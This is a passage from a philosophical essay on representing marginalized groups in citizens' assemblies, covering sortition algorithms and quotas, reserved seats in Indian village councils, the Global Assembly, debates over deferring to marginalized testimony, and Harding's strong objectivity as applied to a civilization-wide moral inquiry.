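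A perspective in this sense comes with a social location, so it is less than a standpoint. But the distinction makes disagreement within a group easier to handle, because a forum that wants the cleaners' perspective doesn't have to decide which cleaner's opinion is authentic.

### Volunteers, quotas and fair chances

In real lotteries, organizers invite thousands of people at random and then choose a panel from those who volunteer. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, put typical response rates at 2 to 5 percent. Some groups, such as college graduates, tend to be overrepresented among the volunteers.

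Stratified sampling corrects for this by dividing people into groups and drawing a fixed number from each. With several traits, it needs a group for every combination, so organizers usually set a quota for each trait instead. They might require a panel of 40 to have between 19 and 21 women, whatever their ages. Quotas cannot correct for differences between volunteers and everyone else within a category. Seats for people without degrees will still go to the few who volunteered, who may be more confident or have more free weekends than others without degrees.

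Quotas can also make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance. In an example from Flanigan and colleagues, three young people and two old people volunteer for a panel that must have two young members and one old member. Equal chances would be three in five. But the two old volunteers compete for one seat, so their chances average one in two, while the three young volunteers compete for two seats, so theirs average two in three.

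A poor method makes the inequality worse than it has to be. The Sortition Foundation, a British organization that recruits assemblies, used to fill seats one at a time from whichever category seemed hardest to fill. In the example, this gives Ella a one-in-three chance. Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, gives her one in two. It works roughly as follows:

1. Start with a few panels that meet the quotas.
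2. Find the odds for drawing each panel that make the lowest individual chance as high as possible.
3. Look for another valid panel that would raise it further, and repeat until there isn't one.
4. Do the same for the next-lowest chance, and so on.
5. Draw one panel at random using the final odds.

In nine of the ten real assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues examined, the older method gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. The assembly with the most volunteers had 1,727 for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4 percent. The lowest chance any volunteer had was at most 0.03 percent under the older method and 2.6 percent under LEXIMIN.

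The volunteers with very low chances were mostly people with several overrepresented traits, who are not usually marginalized. But an unusual combination of traits can also make a person's chance very low. Suppose a pool of 1,000 contains 500 conservative men, 499 liberal women and one conservative woman. Quotas for a panel of 100 could allow everyone a 10 percent chance, yet the older method would alternate between conservative men and liberal women until the last two seats. The conservative woman's chance would be below 1 percent.

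### Quotas that conflict and combinations they miss

Sometimes no possible panel meets all the quotas. Suppose a panel of four needs two women and three night workers, and every night worker who volunteered is a man. Three night workers leave room for only one woman. In one of the ten assemblies, the organizers' targets conflicted in this way, and they had ranked the targets by importance. Whoever ranks the targets decides which groups may be underrepresented when not all the targets can be met.

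A panel can also meet every quota and still leave out people who belong to more than one of the groups. A panel of two white women and two Black men meets a requirement for two women and two Black members but includes no Black women. The court in the General Motors case overlooked Black women in the same way.

Adding a quota for every combination of traits soon becomes impossible because, as *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out, the number of combinations grows exponentially. Eight yes-or-no traits produce 256 combinations, but the largest of the ten assemblies had 170 seats. Organizers can still add quotas for a few combinations they know matter.

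Without quotas for combinations of traits, seats tend to be distributed as if the traits were unrelated. Flanigan and colleagues found this in a British assembly, where the share of seats held by people with a given pair of traits was close to the product of the two separate quotas. For example, if cleaners get 10 percent of the seats and women get half, women who clean would get about 5 percent, even if four-fifths of cleaners are women and their share should be 8 percent. For a few pairs in the British assembly, the share was off by more than 15 percentage points.

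De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, propose choosing a panel at random from all those that meet the quotas. Organizers could in principle do this by drawing random panels from the pool until one met the quotas, but the new algorithm gets the same result much faster. In the 39 real lotteries where the researchers could compare all the methods, it scored 0.91 on a measure of how many distinct combinations a panel contained, compared with 0.82 for LEXIMIN as organizers now run it.

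The greater variety makes selection somewhat less fair to individuals. Across 47 lotteries, the lowest chance any individual had of being selected averaged 3.4 percent under the new algorithm and 8 percent under LEXIMIN. A combined version aims for LEXIMIN's individual chances and keeps almost all the variety, but it is slow, and de Azevedo and Gölz could run it on only 48 of their 86 lotteries.

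### Reserving the top job

India took a more forceful approach in the early 1990s, when a constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council headships for women. Officials listed the councils by an old serial number and reserved every third one, which amounted to choosing at random. In *Women as Policy Makers*, Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) used this as a natural experiment, since any systematic difference between reserved and unreserved councils was probably due to the reservation.

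The researchers surveyed 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. They used villagers' formal requests to measure what women and men wanted.

| | Women's requests | Men's requests | Spending in reserved councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water, West Bengal | 31% | 17% | More |
| Roads, West Bengal | 31% | 25% | More |
| Drinking water, Rajasthan | 54% | 43% | More |
| Roads, Rajasthan | 13% | 23% | Less |

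The percentages are shares of requests about public works. In West Bengal, reserved councils invested in nine more drinking water facilities on average, according to the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action. The results for roads are especially persuasive because female heads spent more on roads where women wanted them and less where they didn't, which a general preference for building can't explain. Women did much of the road-building work in West Bengal, while in Rajasthan men needed roads to travel to jobs elsewhere.

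Chattopadhyay and Duflo found no sign that female heads responded more than male heads to what the women of a particular village had asked for. The female heads seem to have followed priorities they shared with women across the district. This resembles what Mansbridge calls introspective representation, in which legislators do what they themselves think is right and voters rely on having chosen someone like them. It works for needs that most of a group shares, but a woman whose needs differ from those of most other women would gain less from it.

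The reserved post was also the only full-time one on the council. One seat among 100 would give its holder far less influence. Under ordinary competition, women held only 6.5 percent of these full-time posts in the West Bengal district and 1.7 percent in the Rajasthan district.

### One hundred people for the whole world

The closest thing so far to a civilization-wide panel is the Global Assembly, which civil society groups organized in 2021 to discuss the climate and ecological crisis. Its organizers drew 100 points on the globe by lottery, using NASA data to favor densely populated places. A community organization near each point then looked for candidates by knocking on doors and approaching people in the street, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). A second lottery chose 100 of these candidates, who together roughly matched the world's population in age, gender, education and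 views on climate change. Democracy International, which recruited near Cologne, reports that 70 percent of the members earned $10 a day or less.

The lottery was less random when recruiters looked for people locally. Democracy International also asked people it had already found to suggest others, which favors the well connected. In *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, the assembly's outside evaluators (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) ask how random selection can work in a village where everybody knows everybody, or how recruiters can approach strangers where crime is high. Members took part online for 68 hours over about three months. The organizers paid for data and arranged translators, but could not fix power cuts or give people more free time. Because the assembly relied on English, some members depended on translations of uneven quality.

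Members' arguments varied less than their backgrounds. Curato and colleagues found that most members called for fairer and faster climate action within existing political and economic systems. Hardly anyone challenged economic growth under capitalism or questioned whether climate change was real, even though the organizers had selected for different views on climate. The evaluators think the choice of experts helped narrow the range of arguments.

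Selecting by population also works badly when the people with most at stake are few. Kiribati, Tuvalu, the Marshall Islands and the Maldives, all low-lying countries threatened by rising seas, together had about 700,000 inhabitants in 2021. The chance that at least one of 100 points would fall in these countries was about 0.9 percent. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* reports that the organizers hope to use 1,000 points in future, which would raise the chance to only about 8.5 percent. Curato and colleagues sensibly recommend ensuring that the most affected areas have members.

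### A varied group or better-placed members?

That recommendation goes beyond variety because it favors people who are likely to know more about the question. Jeong says variety alone could help a group by keeping everyone's biases from pointing in the same direction and by bringing in information or assumptions that other members lack. Neither benefit requires any member to be a better judge than the rest. On this reasoning, the Global Assembly lost at least a chance to test its conclusions when nobody defended climate skepticism, though standpoint theorists would worry more if islanders were absent.

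The best-known mathematical argument for variety is a theorem that the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In it, problem solvers look for the best of a limited number of options. Each starts from some option and either improves on it or gets stuck. The solvers all rank the options in the same way, and none always finds the best one, but whenever one gets stuck short of it, another in the population can do better. A single type of solver has the best average score. Under these conditions, if the pool of candidates is large enough, a sufficiently large group chosen at random will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the best individuals.

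For example, suppose a company has four possible schedules, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and is equally likely to start from any of them. An expert can turn either of the two worst schedules into the third, but can't improve the third. Her average result is 3.25, and a group of three experts who think exactly as she does has the same average. Suppose instead that one person can turn the first schedule into the third, another can turn the second into the third, and a cleaner can turn the third into the fourth. Alone they average 3, 2.75 and 2.75, but together they always reach 4.

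The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. In a large enough pool, the best individuals are all copies of the same solver, so adding more of them doesn't help. The random group is large enough to include someone who can make progress wherever the others get stuck, so the assumptions guarantee that it does better. Thompson also thought that Hong and Page's computer simulations showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity, though the philosopher Daniel Singer has since argued that diversity explains the results better.

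Thompson is right that little about real experts follows from the theorem, since they are not clones. Applying it to a moral forum raises a further problem, because it assumes that everyone recognizes a better option on seeing it. When the cleaner proposes the fourth schedule, a manager who doesn't think missed school pickups matter will consider it worse, and the group will stay with the third. Variety helps most when people already agree on what counts as an improvement, but moral disputes are often about that.

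The two reasons for inclusion also justify different numbers of seats. Variety might justify one or two seats for almost any missing outlook. If a group is especially well placed to understand a question, a forum has reason to give it more than its proportional share. Reserving five seats in 100 for a group that is 0.5 percent of the population would make its members, on average, about ten times as likely as other people to serve. That is far from an equal chance, and it would also give the group ten times its proportional share of any vote. Mansbridge distinguishes discussion, which needs every relevant perspective, from a fair vote, which needs proportional numbers. An assembly could therefore add seats for discussion and weight the final vote by population, but telling islanders that their votes count for a tenth of everyone else's would be unlikely to earn their trust.

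### Who decides which groups count?

Reserving seats for a group can suggest that its members are all alike. For Mansbridge, the greatest drawback of choosing groups for representation is this *essentialism*, the belief that all members of a group share a fixed nature that nobody else has. If only women can represent women, it seems to follow that any woman can represent them, and that women cannot represent men. Even some Black feminists who challenged white women's dominance of the feminist movement wrote as if all Black women had a single standpoint.

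Mansbridge would reduce the danger by seating several members of a group, so that their differences show. One person is in theory enough to bring a fact or an insight into a discussion, but a lone member may be afraid to speak, and others may dismiss what she says as a personal quirk. Mansbridge thinks that two Black congressmen of the 1980s, William Gray and George Crockett, represented Black Americans better together than either could have alone. Gray chaired the House Budget Committee and did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, while Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing the Palestinian leader Yasir Arafat a visa.

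Her other safeguard is to justify the seats by a group's history instead of its nature. Skeptics had asked why anyone should represent women or Lithuanians but not left-handers or redheads. Mansbridge replies that left-handers do belong in the discussion when their experience is relevant, as it is to the design of surgical instruments. For lasting arrangements, she suggests three questions:

- Does the group have fewer representatives than chance would produce?
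- Do its members consider themselves able to represent themselves?
- Have dominant groups ever deliberately made it hard or illegal for them to do so?

These questions explain why women have a stronger claim than redheads, and why that claim can lapse once the barriers are gone. They work less well for people who do not yet think of themselves as a group. No organizer in 1980 would have set a quota for neurodivergent people, because nobody had the concept. Beings that cannot testify would fail the second question no matter how badly others treated them.

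Random selection offers some protection when the list of quotas is incomplete. De Azevedo and Gölz tested this by removing one quota at a time, such as age, and checking how often a panel met it anyway. Choosing at random from all panels that satisfied the remaining quotas did better than the methods organizers now use. For a fair number of traits, those methods had no chance of meeting the missing quota. But a large random panel can include people from a group that nobody has named without anyone, including those people, noticing what they have in common.

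An inquiry meant to last for centuries could leave some seats empty at the start and fill them as new groups came forward. If the existing members alone judged these groups' claims to a seat, they could keep out the people most likely to disagree with them. Giving part of that decision to a separate panel, drawn by lot and replaced often, would make this harder.

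## Should a forum defer to marginalized speakers?

Once the cleaners have their seats, the other members have to decide how to treat what they say. They could weigh it along with everything else they hear, or they could defer, which means adopting the cleaners' judgment as their own because of who the cleaners are or what they have experienced. Deference looks like a direct cure for prejudice, since a listener who has resolved to believe someone can't give her too little credibility. But it also makes the assembly's conclusions depend heavily on which cleaners got the seats.

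### Taking someone's word for it

Philosophers disagree about whether adults should form moral beliefs by taking someone else's word, as most people do with a plumber about a blocked sink. Alison Hills, a leading pessimist about moral testimony, thinks it can leave the listener without moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and recognize the same wrong elsewhere. A manager who accepts on someone's word that the cleaners' schedule is unfair, without understanding why, might write an equally unfair holiday policy.

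The philosopher Laurence Thomas made an early case for deference, arguing that listeners owe a presumption of trust to people who describe what it is like to belong to a group that society looks down on. *Why You Ought to Defer*, by Pearlman and Williams, quotes his argument that no amount of imagination can give one person another's experiences and memories.

In Karen Jones's best-known example, a man called Peter lives in a cooperative house where everyone must agree on new members. The women reject several male applicants as sexist. Peter opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. He thinks it would be irresponsible simply to trust the women, so he moves out. Jones thinks he should have believed them.

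Pearlman and Williams turn this permission into a duty. In their main example, a non-binary customer tells a café owner that it is harmful to mark an all-gender toilet with a mermaid or an alien, but doesn't explain why. They argue that the owner should believe the customer if she has reason to think the customer knows more about the matter, has no good reason to reject the claim, and ought to trust the customer's assurance. Other considerations can override the duty. If most non-binary people disagreed with the customer, for instance, the owner should at least suspend judgment.

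Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, largely agrees, and asks whether philosophers should defer even when they are doing philosophy. When he taught a course in an English prison, a man he calls Nick told him that nobody had offered him a boiled egg in several years, and that this was a real injustice. Chamberlain believed him, though he still can't fully explain why it was an injustice. He suspects that people outside prison cannot judge how a trivial deprivation feels on top of many other humiliations.

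Pearlman and Williams think marginalized people can usually give reasons for such judgments. Chamberlain doubts this, because people often feel that something is wrong well before they can say why. He recommends that philosophers first trust such testimony, then examine it over a long period with the people who gave it, and accept that their trust will sometimes be misplaced.

That is sensible advice for starting an inquiry, but an assembly also has to reach a conclusion. Chamberlain admits that he can't tell how severe the injustice to Nick was. An assembly with a limited budget would have to compare it with other injustices, and believing everyone who reports one doesn't help the assembly rank them.

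### Facts, experiences and verdicts

A cleaner might tell an assembly four different things:

- The company changed her shifts four times in March.
- The changes left her anxious and humiliated.
- The schedule is unjust.
- The assembly should ban shift changes at less than two weeks' notice.

She is very well placed to know the facts about her shifts, and even better placed to know how they made her feel. Whether the schedule is unjust depends partly on those things, but also on what her employer owes her and how the alternatives would affect other people. Whether the proposed ban is justified depends on even more, such as whether hospitals could still get their wards cleaned during an outbreak.

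Facts and moral verdicts are not always easy to separate. In a review of Jones's paper, Wiland (1999) suggested that Peter would be relying on others only for the fact that the applicants treated women differently, and could make the moral judgment himself. Jones had anticipated this objection, arguing that sexism is *unjustified* differential treatment, so anyone who accepts that a man is sexist has already accepted a moral judgment. Wiland answered that Peter could presume that differential treatment is unjustified until he learned otherwise. Jones (1999) replied that this presumption would not work in a society where almost all social norms differ for men and women.

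Jones seems right about Peter, who can't tell which differences matter, but his case shows only that deferring on verdicts is sometimes reasonable. Pearlman and Williams base the duty to defer largely on the speaker's greater knowledge of *nonmoral* matters, so the case for deference should weaken as a question depends more on other things.

Jones also separates testimony from advice about what a particular person should do. An adviser usually needs to know a lot about the listener's values and circumstances, so Jones thinks advice belongs mainly between people who are close, while testimony can pass between strangers. Members of a world assembly would mostly be strangers, so on her account they would have better grounds for believing a delegate who says a practice is unjust than for adopting that delegate's solution.

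Conflicting testimony is harder to handle. David Borman, whose work Chamberlain discusses, thinks that all people are best placed to judge their own interests, so everyone should defer to first-person moral testimony from people with different experiences. This would include the managers. Chamberlain considers men who complain that women are unjustly taking their jobs. He would trust the women who disagree, because they know how the change relates to a longer history of exclusion. His conclusion is plausible, but he reaches it by considering that history, not just by deferring to the women's testimony.

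### Who gets into the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to how people apply them. In his 2020 essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he recalls that a journalist offered to hand him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. The story was about a kind of poor, segregated neighborhood that he had not grown up in either. He writes that if he had, he probably would not have been on the phone with her.

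His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some rooms, such as newsrooms and conference rooms, have far more influence than others.
2. People reach them through a series of filters, including schooling, money and immigration law. The injustices under discussion often keep out the people who suffer most from them.
3. Members of a marginalized group who do get in therefore tend to differ from the rest of the group in ways that matter.
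4. Listeners who defer to them give them authority over experiences they may never have had, and over people who never arrive.
5. The group's best-placed members can then steer its agenda and resources toward their own concerns. This is elite capture.
6. Meanwhile, the listeners can feel that they have done their part, though they have taken no responsibility for the conclusion or for the people outside.

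Táíwò uses Nigerian Americans, his own community, as an example. United States immigration law favored skilled workers like his parents, which helps explain why the group is so well educated. By his figures, about 112,000 Nigerian Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million people in Nigeria live on less than a dollar a day. An American who asks a Nigerian professor about Nigerian poverty is therefore asking someone whom immigration law selected partly for not being poor.

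This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Táíwò grants that deference is often an improvement on what came before, and that the marginalized person in the room may well know more than anyone else there. Pearlman and Williams respond that listeners should seek out other members of the group and not treat one colleague's experience as typical. This is a good rule, but it requires listeners to look beyond the people already in the room, which is roughly what Táíwò wants.

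Táíwò proposes building new rooms, and his example is Flint, Michigan, where officials changed the water supply in 2014. Within a month, residents reported that the water smelled bad and had changed color. The state's environmental agency insisted it was safe. Residents joined forces with scientists who had laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbors, and showed that the agency's report was false. By 2020 the state had agreed to a $600 million settlement. Táíwò remarks that the residents needed the lead out of their water, not someone to understand how it felt to be poisoned.

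Scientists used the residents' knowledge to decide where to look, and a test that anyone could repeat then settled the matter. A similar partnership could settle the factual part of many moral disputes.

### Five delegates for 20 million herders

Suppose a world assembly is considering a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population. The drive would permanently eliminate a biting fly that infects cattle. The assembly reserves five seats for a herding people of 20 million. Applicants must fill in an online form in English, so all five delegates come from the tenth of the group who live in cities, have degrees and speak English.

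Among these city dwellers, 80 percent support the plan. They have read the safety studies and seen relatives lose animals. Only 30 percent of the rural herders support it. They avoid the flies by moving with the seasons, and they fear that ranching companies will claim the land once the flies are gone, because herders hold no legal title to it. Support in the whole group is therefore

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%.

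If the five delegates are drawn at random from the city dwellers, the chance that at least three support the plan is about 94 percent. If they were drawn at random from the whole group, it would be about 24 percent. Adding seats without changing the form would make things worse, because with 15 delegates from the cities, the chance of a majority in favor rises above 99 percent.

Without deference, the delegates have five votes in an assembly of, say, 100. If everyone else defers, they effectively have all 100. The assembly then overlooks the worry about land titles, along with anything that only people who move with the herds would notice. The delegates may instead raise discrimination in universities and hiring, a real injustice that they know well. They might even agree unanimously, and an assembly that looked for consensus only among the people present would take this as a reason to defer.

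Several checks could reveal the problem.

| Check | What it could reveal | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contact: delegates take the proposal back to rural areas between sessions, with independent interpreters | The fear of losing land | Delegates choose whom to meet |
| Published dissent: the assembly prints objections from within the group beside the delegates' statement | Disagreement that the delegates did not report | Dissenters stay silent for fear of reprisals |
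| Recall: members of the group can vote a delegate out | Anger at what a delegate said in their name | Few members know what she said |
| Rotation: new delegates replace the old ones every session | Problems that earlier delegates never raised | The new delegates come from the same tenth |

Contact should come first, because people can't recall a delegate for statements they have never heard about. A survey of 200 randomly chosen members of the group would also help. It would usually put support between about 28 and 42 percent, enough to show that most of the group did not share the view of most delegates, but it would not show who was right. The delegates might know that the flies will soon spread to the herders' safe pastures, and members could recall them for saying so.

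### Inclusion instead of deference

Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, argue that standpoint theory doesn't recommend deference. They think calls for deference usually rest on the thesis, which Tilton rejects, that privileged people can't understand oppression they don't suffer. Without that thesis, listeners have no excuse for leaving the work of understanding to others.

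Tilton and Toole also worry that listeners who habitually defer get no practice at asking questions or looking for evidence, a problem they call epistemic laziness. The café owner who takes down her sign can't explain the decision to an employee, and may not notice the next sign that does the same harm. They think listeners should give marginalized people's testimony *special weight* on topics where marginalization is relevant, and treat a surprising claim as a reason to investigate further. This applies equally when the claim contradicts a progressive consensus.

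The difference between giving testimony weight and deferring to it becomes clear when delegates disagree. Suppose a listener gives a claim a probability of 0.1 and assigns a delegate's report a likelihood ratio of 9. After one delegate supports the claim, her probability rises to 0.5. If an equally credible and independent delegate then denies it, her probability falls back to 0.1. Someone who had deferred to the first delegate would have considered the matter settled and might never have asked the second.

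Tilton and Toole are a little unfair to their opponents. Pearlman and Williams require only that the speaker know more than the listener, which is also why people defer to plumbers. They also let the café owner read further, but say she should not do so with the aim of undermining the testimony. That may be polite in a café, but an assembly about to do something irreversible has to look for evidence that it is wrong.

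*Zetetic standpoint epistemology* offers a more precise rule by dividing inquiry into choosing a question, gathering evidence and closing the question. Social location helps an inquirer decide where to gather evidence, but the post treats it as a stand-in for better information. If she learns that only one of two people from the same racial minority has suffered discrimination, she should therefore go to that person first. This falls short of complete deference, although the post leaves open whether there are moral reasons to defer more.

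In the herders' case, the rule would have the assembly consult people who are not in the room. Group membership is a reason to consult the delegates before someone outside the group. But once the assembly knows that the delegates live in cities and that the dispute is about grazing land, it has a better reason to consult the people who graze animals there. The assembly still has to reach its own conclusion, whatever they say.

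### Who does the explaining?

Asking people for their reasons can burden them. In *Epistemic Exploitation*, Berenstain (2016) uses that term for cases in which privileged people compel marginalized people to educate them about oppression. The work is usually unpaid and often distressing, and it takes time away from their own projects. Refusing can also harm them. In Berenstain's example, a stranger touches the hair of a Black woman, Amina, who tells her not to. A white acquaintance then asks Amina why she was so rude. If she is too tired to explain, he may decide that she fits the stereotype of the angry Black woman. If she explains, he may not believe her and demand further proof.

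In a worldwide inquiry, the burden of explaining things to outsiders would be heaviest for small groups. A group that makes up 0.5 percent of humanity has 199 outsiders for each member. If every outsider asked one member for a half-hour explanation, members would spend an average of about 100 hours each on explanations.

This is a serious difficulty for Tilton and Toole, who want listeners to ask why a speaker thinks as she does. Pearlman and Williams defend deference partly because it spares the speaker from having to answer such questions. But people outside the group won't learn much if they may not ask. In *Epistemic Entrapment*, Neal (2018) accepts that Berenstain has identified bad norms of inquiry but objects that her account creates further barriers.

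Organizers can remove much of the conflict by paying witnesses, recording their testimony so that nobody has to repeat it, and making other members read it before asking anything. Members who already understand the testimony could explain it to the rest, as Berenstain recommends. She does not object to people freely choosing to teach others about their oppression, but the choice is free only if witnesses can decline without hurting their group's case.

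That last condition is hard to meet if the inquiry will go ahead anyway. The philosopher Blas Radi, writing for philosophie InDebate, describes *epistemic extortion*, in which institutions ask trans groups and others to collaborate on projects that will affect them whether or not they take part. The herders would be in this position if the assembly could approve the gene drive without them. Even if they were paid, they would not be choosing freely, because they could only stay away and let others describe their lives, or do the work and lend the decision some legitimacy.

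Berenstain also objects to listeners who treat the existence of oppression as open to debate. A moral inquiry can't fully meet this objection, because it must be able to examine any claim on which a decision depends. It can at least check claims against records and other witnesses before questioning the person who made them again.

### When listeners cannot judge the evidence

Some deference will remain however hard people work. Pearlman and Williams cite the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued that it is sometimes rational for a layperson to let an expert do her thinking. An assembly member with a few weeks to consider dozens of groups can't learn what herders learn over a lifetime. If she refuses to rely on the herders, she will probably rely on whoever wrote the briefing instead.

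She can still ask whether anyone has checked the people she relies on. Most people who trust climate scientists can't follow the models, but they know that other scientists can, and that these scientists publish their disagreements. Published dissent and recall could provide a similar check on delegates, though a less reliable one, since herders who disagree with a delegate may have no way to publish.

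Pearlman and Williams also separate believing testimony from acting on it. A café owner who isn't convinced can still take down the sign, because a different one costs her little. Suppose an assembly gives the herders' warning a probability *q* of being right, that ignoring a correct warning would do harm *H*, and that waiting to find out would cost *D*. It has reason to wait if

*qH* > *D*.

With *q* = 0.2, *H* = 50 and *D* = 5, the expected harm is 10, so the assembly should wait even though it thinks the warning is probably wrong. It could use the time to survey the grazing land and grant the herders legal title.

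But cattle, including some of the herders' own, would keep dying during the delay. Powerful groups can issue warnings too, and ranchers who profit from the delay could prolong it with repeated warnings. The assembly would need to set a deadline and say publicly that the decision to wait was its own.

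## Can strong objectivity guide a civilization-wide inquiry?

An assembly that takes responsibility for its own decision has to identify the assumptions all its members share. The philosopher of science Sandra Harding argued that ordinary methods of inquiry are bad at this. Her remedy, strong objectivity, is to start from the lives of marginalized people and to study the inquirers as critically as their subject.

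### Biases that comparison cannot reveal

Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, grants that scientific methods are fairly good at removing biases that differ among scientists. When several teams repeat an experiment, assumptions peculiar to one team show up as a difference in its results. An assumption that every team shares produces no such difference, and the usual methods give scientists no way to look for it, so research challenges it only by chance.

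Suppose two committees each estimate how many hours a week a typical person spends looking after a sick relative. As in the toy model of averaging, each estimate is the truth *T* plus a shared bias *b* and a private error *e*. The difference between the estimates is

(*T* + *b* + *e*₁) − (*T* + *b* + *e*₂) = *e*₁ − *e*₂.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the estimates share, and comparing the estimates can't reveal it. If the true figure is 60 hours and three committees all forget about nights, they might report 38, 40 and 42. They could argue about the two-hour gaps without noticing that all three figures are about 20 hours too low. If a carer then reports 58, she might be exaggerating, but the much larger gap gives them a reason to ask about nights.

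Harding thinks inquirers introduce many of their shared assumptions before any testing begins, when they choose a problem and define its terms. Philosophers of science call this stage the context of discovery, and many have thought it has no rational method. A committee that asks how many carers have "given up work" has already assumed that care isn't work, and counting the carers carefully won't correct that assumption.

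Harding takes her main example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Men in ruling groups could devote themselves to abstract ideas because women looked after everyone's bodies and homes. The better the women did this, the less the men noticed that it was work, and it came to seem part of women's nature. Anyone who starts from the women's lives can ask why women do most of this work, and how that affects the economy, the state and the schools.

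### Starting from a life without accepting a belief

In Harding's view, marginalized people's lives supply the problems, but the answers may lie elsewhere, for instance in policymakers' decisions. She is not proposing to replace experts' beliefs with marginalized people's beliefs. She points out that Hegel was not a slave and Marx was not a factory worker. She also expects men to produce feminist knowledge by starting from women's lives, as John Stuart Mill and Frederick Douglass did.

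Suppose a woman who has nursed her father for six years tells an assembly that nobody owes her anything, because this is what daughters do. The members could accept her belief and close the question, or they could start from her life and ask why her brothers do less, who saves money because she does the work, and what would have happened if she had refused. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, defends the second, critical attitude against Bright's proposal to rely on a majority vote.

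The danger is that an inquirer will dismiss whatever she doesn't want to hear. The daughter may have thought about all this and still believe she is doing her duty. The inquirer should share her explanation of that belief with the daughter, let the daughter answer, and be just as critical of her own belief that the daughter is exploited.

### Criticism from everywhere, or from somewhere in particular?

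The philosopher Helen Longino has a rival account of objectivity that does not rank anyone's social position. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* summarizes it, a community is objective to the extent that it meets four norms:

- It has public venues where people can criticize claims.
- It changes its theories in response to criticism.
- It judges claims by publicly recognized standards.
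- It treats members as intellectual equals, allowing for differences in expertise but not in social power.

An assembly could admit every critic and still hear from few carers, because they can't leave the house. Harding would have its members go and find out what carers' lives are like. But her approach also needs something like Longino's norms, because once a carer has raised the question of night care, the assembly needs a public standard for deciding how many hours to count.

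A physicist once asked Harding whether democracy in science meant putting 52 randomly chosen people in charge of national physics projects. She did not mean that, and she complained that even highly educated people rarely associate democracy with real dialogue.

Sally Haslanger gives a more recent statement of the standpoint view in *Science benefits from multiple standpoints* (2025). She explains that people want scientific justification to be public and replicable because knowledge is a source of power, and a democratic society should not base collective decisions on evidence that nobody else can check. Historically, this has meant using evidence that is in principle available to anyone, whatever their perspective. According to the essay's introduction, her own thesis goes beyond calling for diverse perspectives and holds that questioning the dominant social structure can make scientific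 knowledge deeper and more reliable.

For example, adding a carer to a panel on employment would make it more diverse. The panel would question the structure by asking why so many full-time jobs are set up for workers who have someone else at home. Anyone could then check the answer against working hours and school timetables, so an inquiry can begin from a particular life and still meet the public standard Haslanger describes.

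### A procedure with a paper trail

Harding wrote about the sciences, so turning her principle into rules for a worldwide moral inquiry means extending it. She lists the stages at which widely shared beliefs function as evidence, from choosing problems to deciding when to stop. Five of these stages matter most for a moral forum.

| Point | What organizers would do differently | Record that would show it |
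|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Collect questions from people who bear the costs of an arrangement before experts draft a list | Every question received, with a reason for each rejection |
| Describing the cases | Print descriptions by the people involved beside the official ones | Both descriptions, and the categories the assembly added or refused |
| Admitting evidence | Check whether a rule shuts out one group far more than others | How much evidence each rule excluded, by group |
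| Judging arguments | Study what members stand to lose, and have outsiders look for premises that nobody disputed | Members' interests, the premises, and whether the conclusion survives without them |
| Deciding when to stop | Set a rule in advance, and keep looking for objections after members agree | The rule, the last groups consulted, unanswered objections and grounds for reopening |

Suppose a world assembly wants to know what societies owe unpaid carers. Its experts would probably first ask whether governments should pay carers, and how much. Carers might ask who takes over when they are ill, or whether they will have a pension. One might ask, "Am I allowed to stop?" That question changes the inquiry, because a carer could be well paid and still not be free to stop.

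The assembly then has to describe what carers do. A daughter might spend 4 hours a day washing, feeding and lifting her father, and another 12 unable to leave the house in case he falls. At $15 an hour, her day's work is worth $60 if only the 4 hours count and $240 if all 16 do. The larger sum may be too high, since she can read or watch television for some of that time. But the assembly can't discuss the 12 hours if its form has no column for them, a problem the cleaning company's forms also had. The assembly should also ask the father to describe the care, since he may say that he never wanted so much supervision.

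Rules of evidence can look neutral but affect groups very unevenly. If the assembly accepted only statements with supporting documents, it might exclude 150 of 200 submissions from carers (75 percent) and 2 of 40 from government departments (5 percent). That gap would be a good reason to see whether interviewers could check the carers' claims another way, though it would not prove the rule wrong, because the carers' submissions might really be less reliable.

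When members judge the arguments, they may all accept that people care for relatives out of love and that payment would therefore be inappropriate. Suppose a survey of the members finds that 70 of the 100 rely on a relative's unpaid care. That is a reason to look harder at a premise that suits them, though it doesn't refute the argument. Many surgeons love their work, and nobody thinks they should do it for nothing. Carers' premises need the same scrutiny. If they argue that every hour of useful work creates a debt, the assembly could point out that someone who mows a neighbor's lawn unasked isn't owed payment.

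People may agree on the facts and still disagree about what follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of women who become poorer after a divorce. Conservatives may conclude that women are better off married. Feminists may answer that marriage, with its division of paid and unpaid work, left the women so vulnerable. A record of each side's premises would at least show where they disagree.

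Deciding when to stop is hardest, because agreement among the members may only mean that they share a bias. The assembly could keep consulting randomly chosen groups of affected people until, for example, 30 in a row had raised no serious new objection. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if each group had a 10 percent chance of raising one, 30 in a row would raise none about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Ruling out a 1 percent chance with similar confidence would take about 300 groups. That might be excessive for a carers' allowance, which a later assembly could change, but not for a decision to alter human biology permanently.

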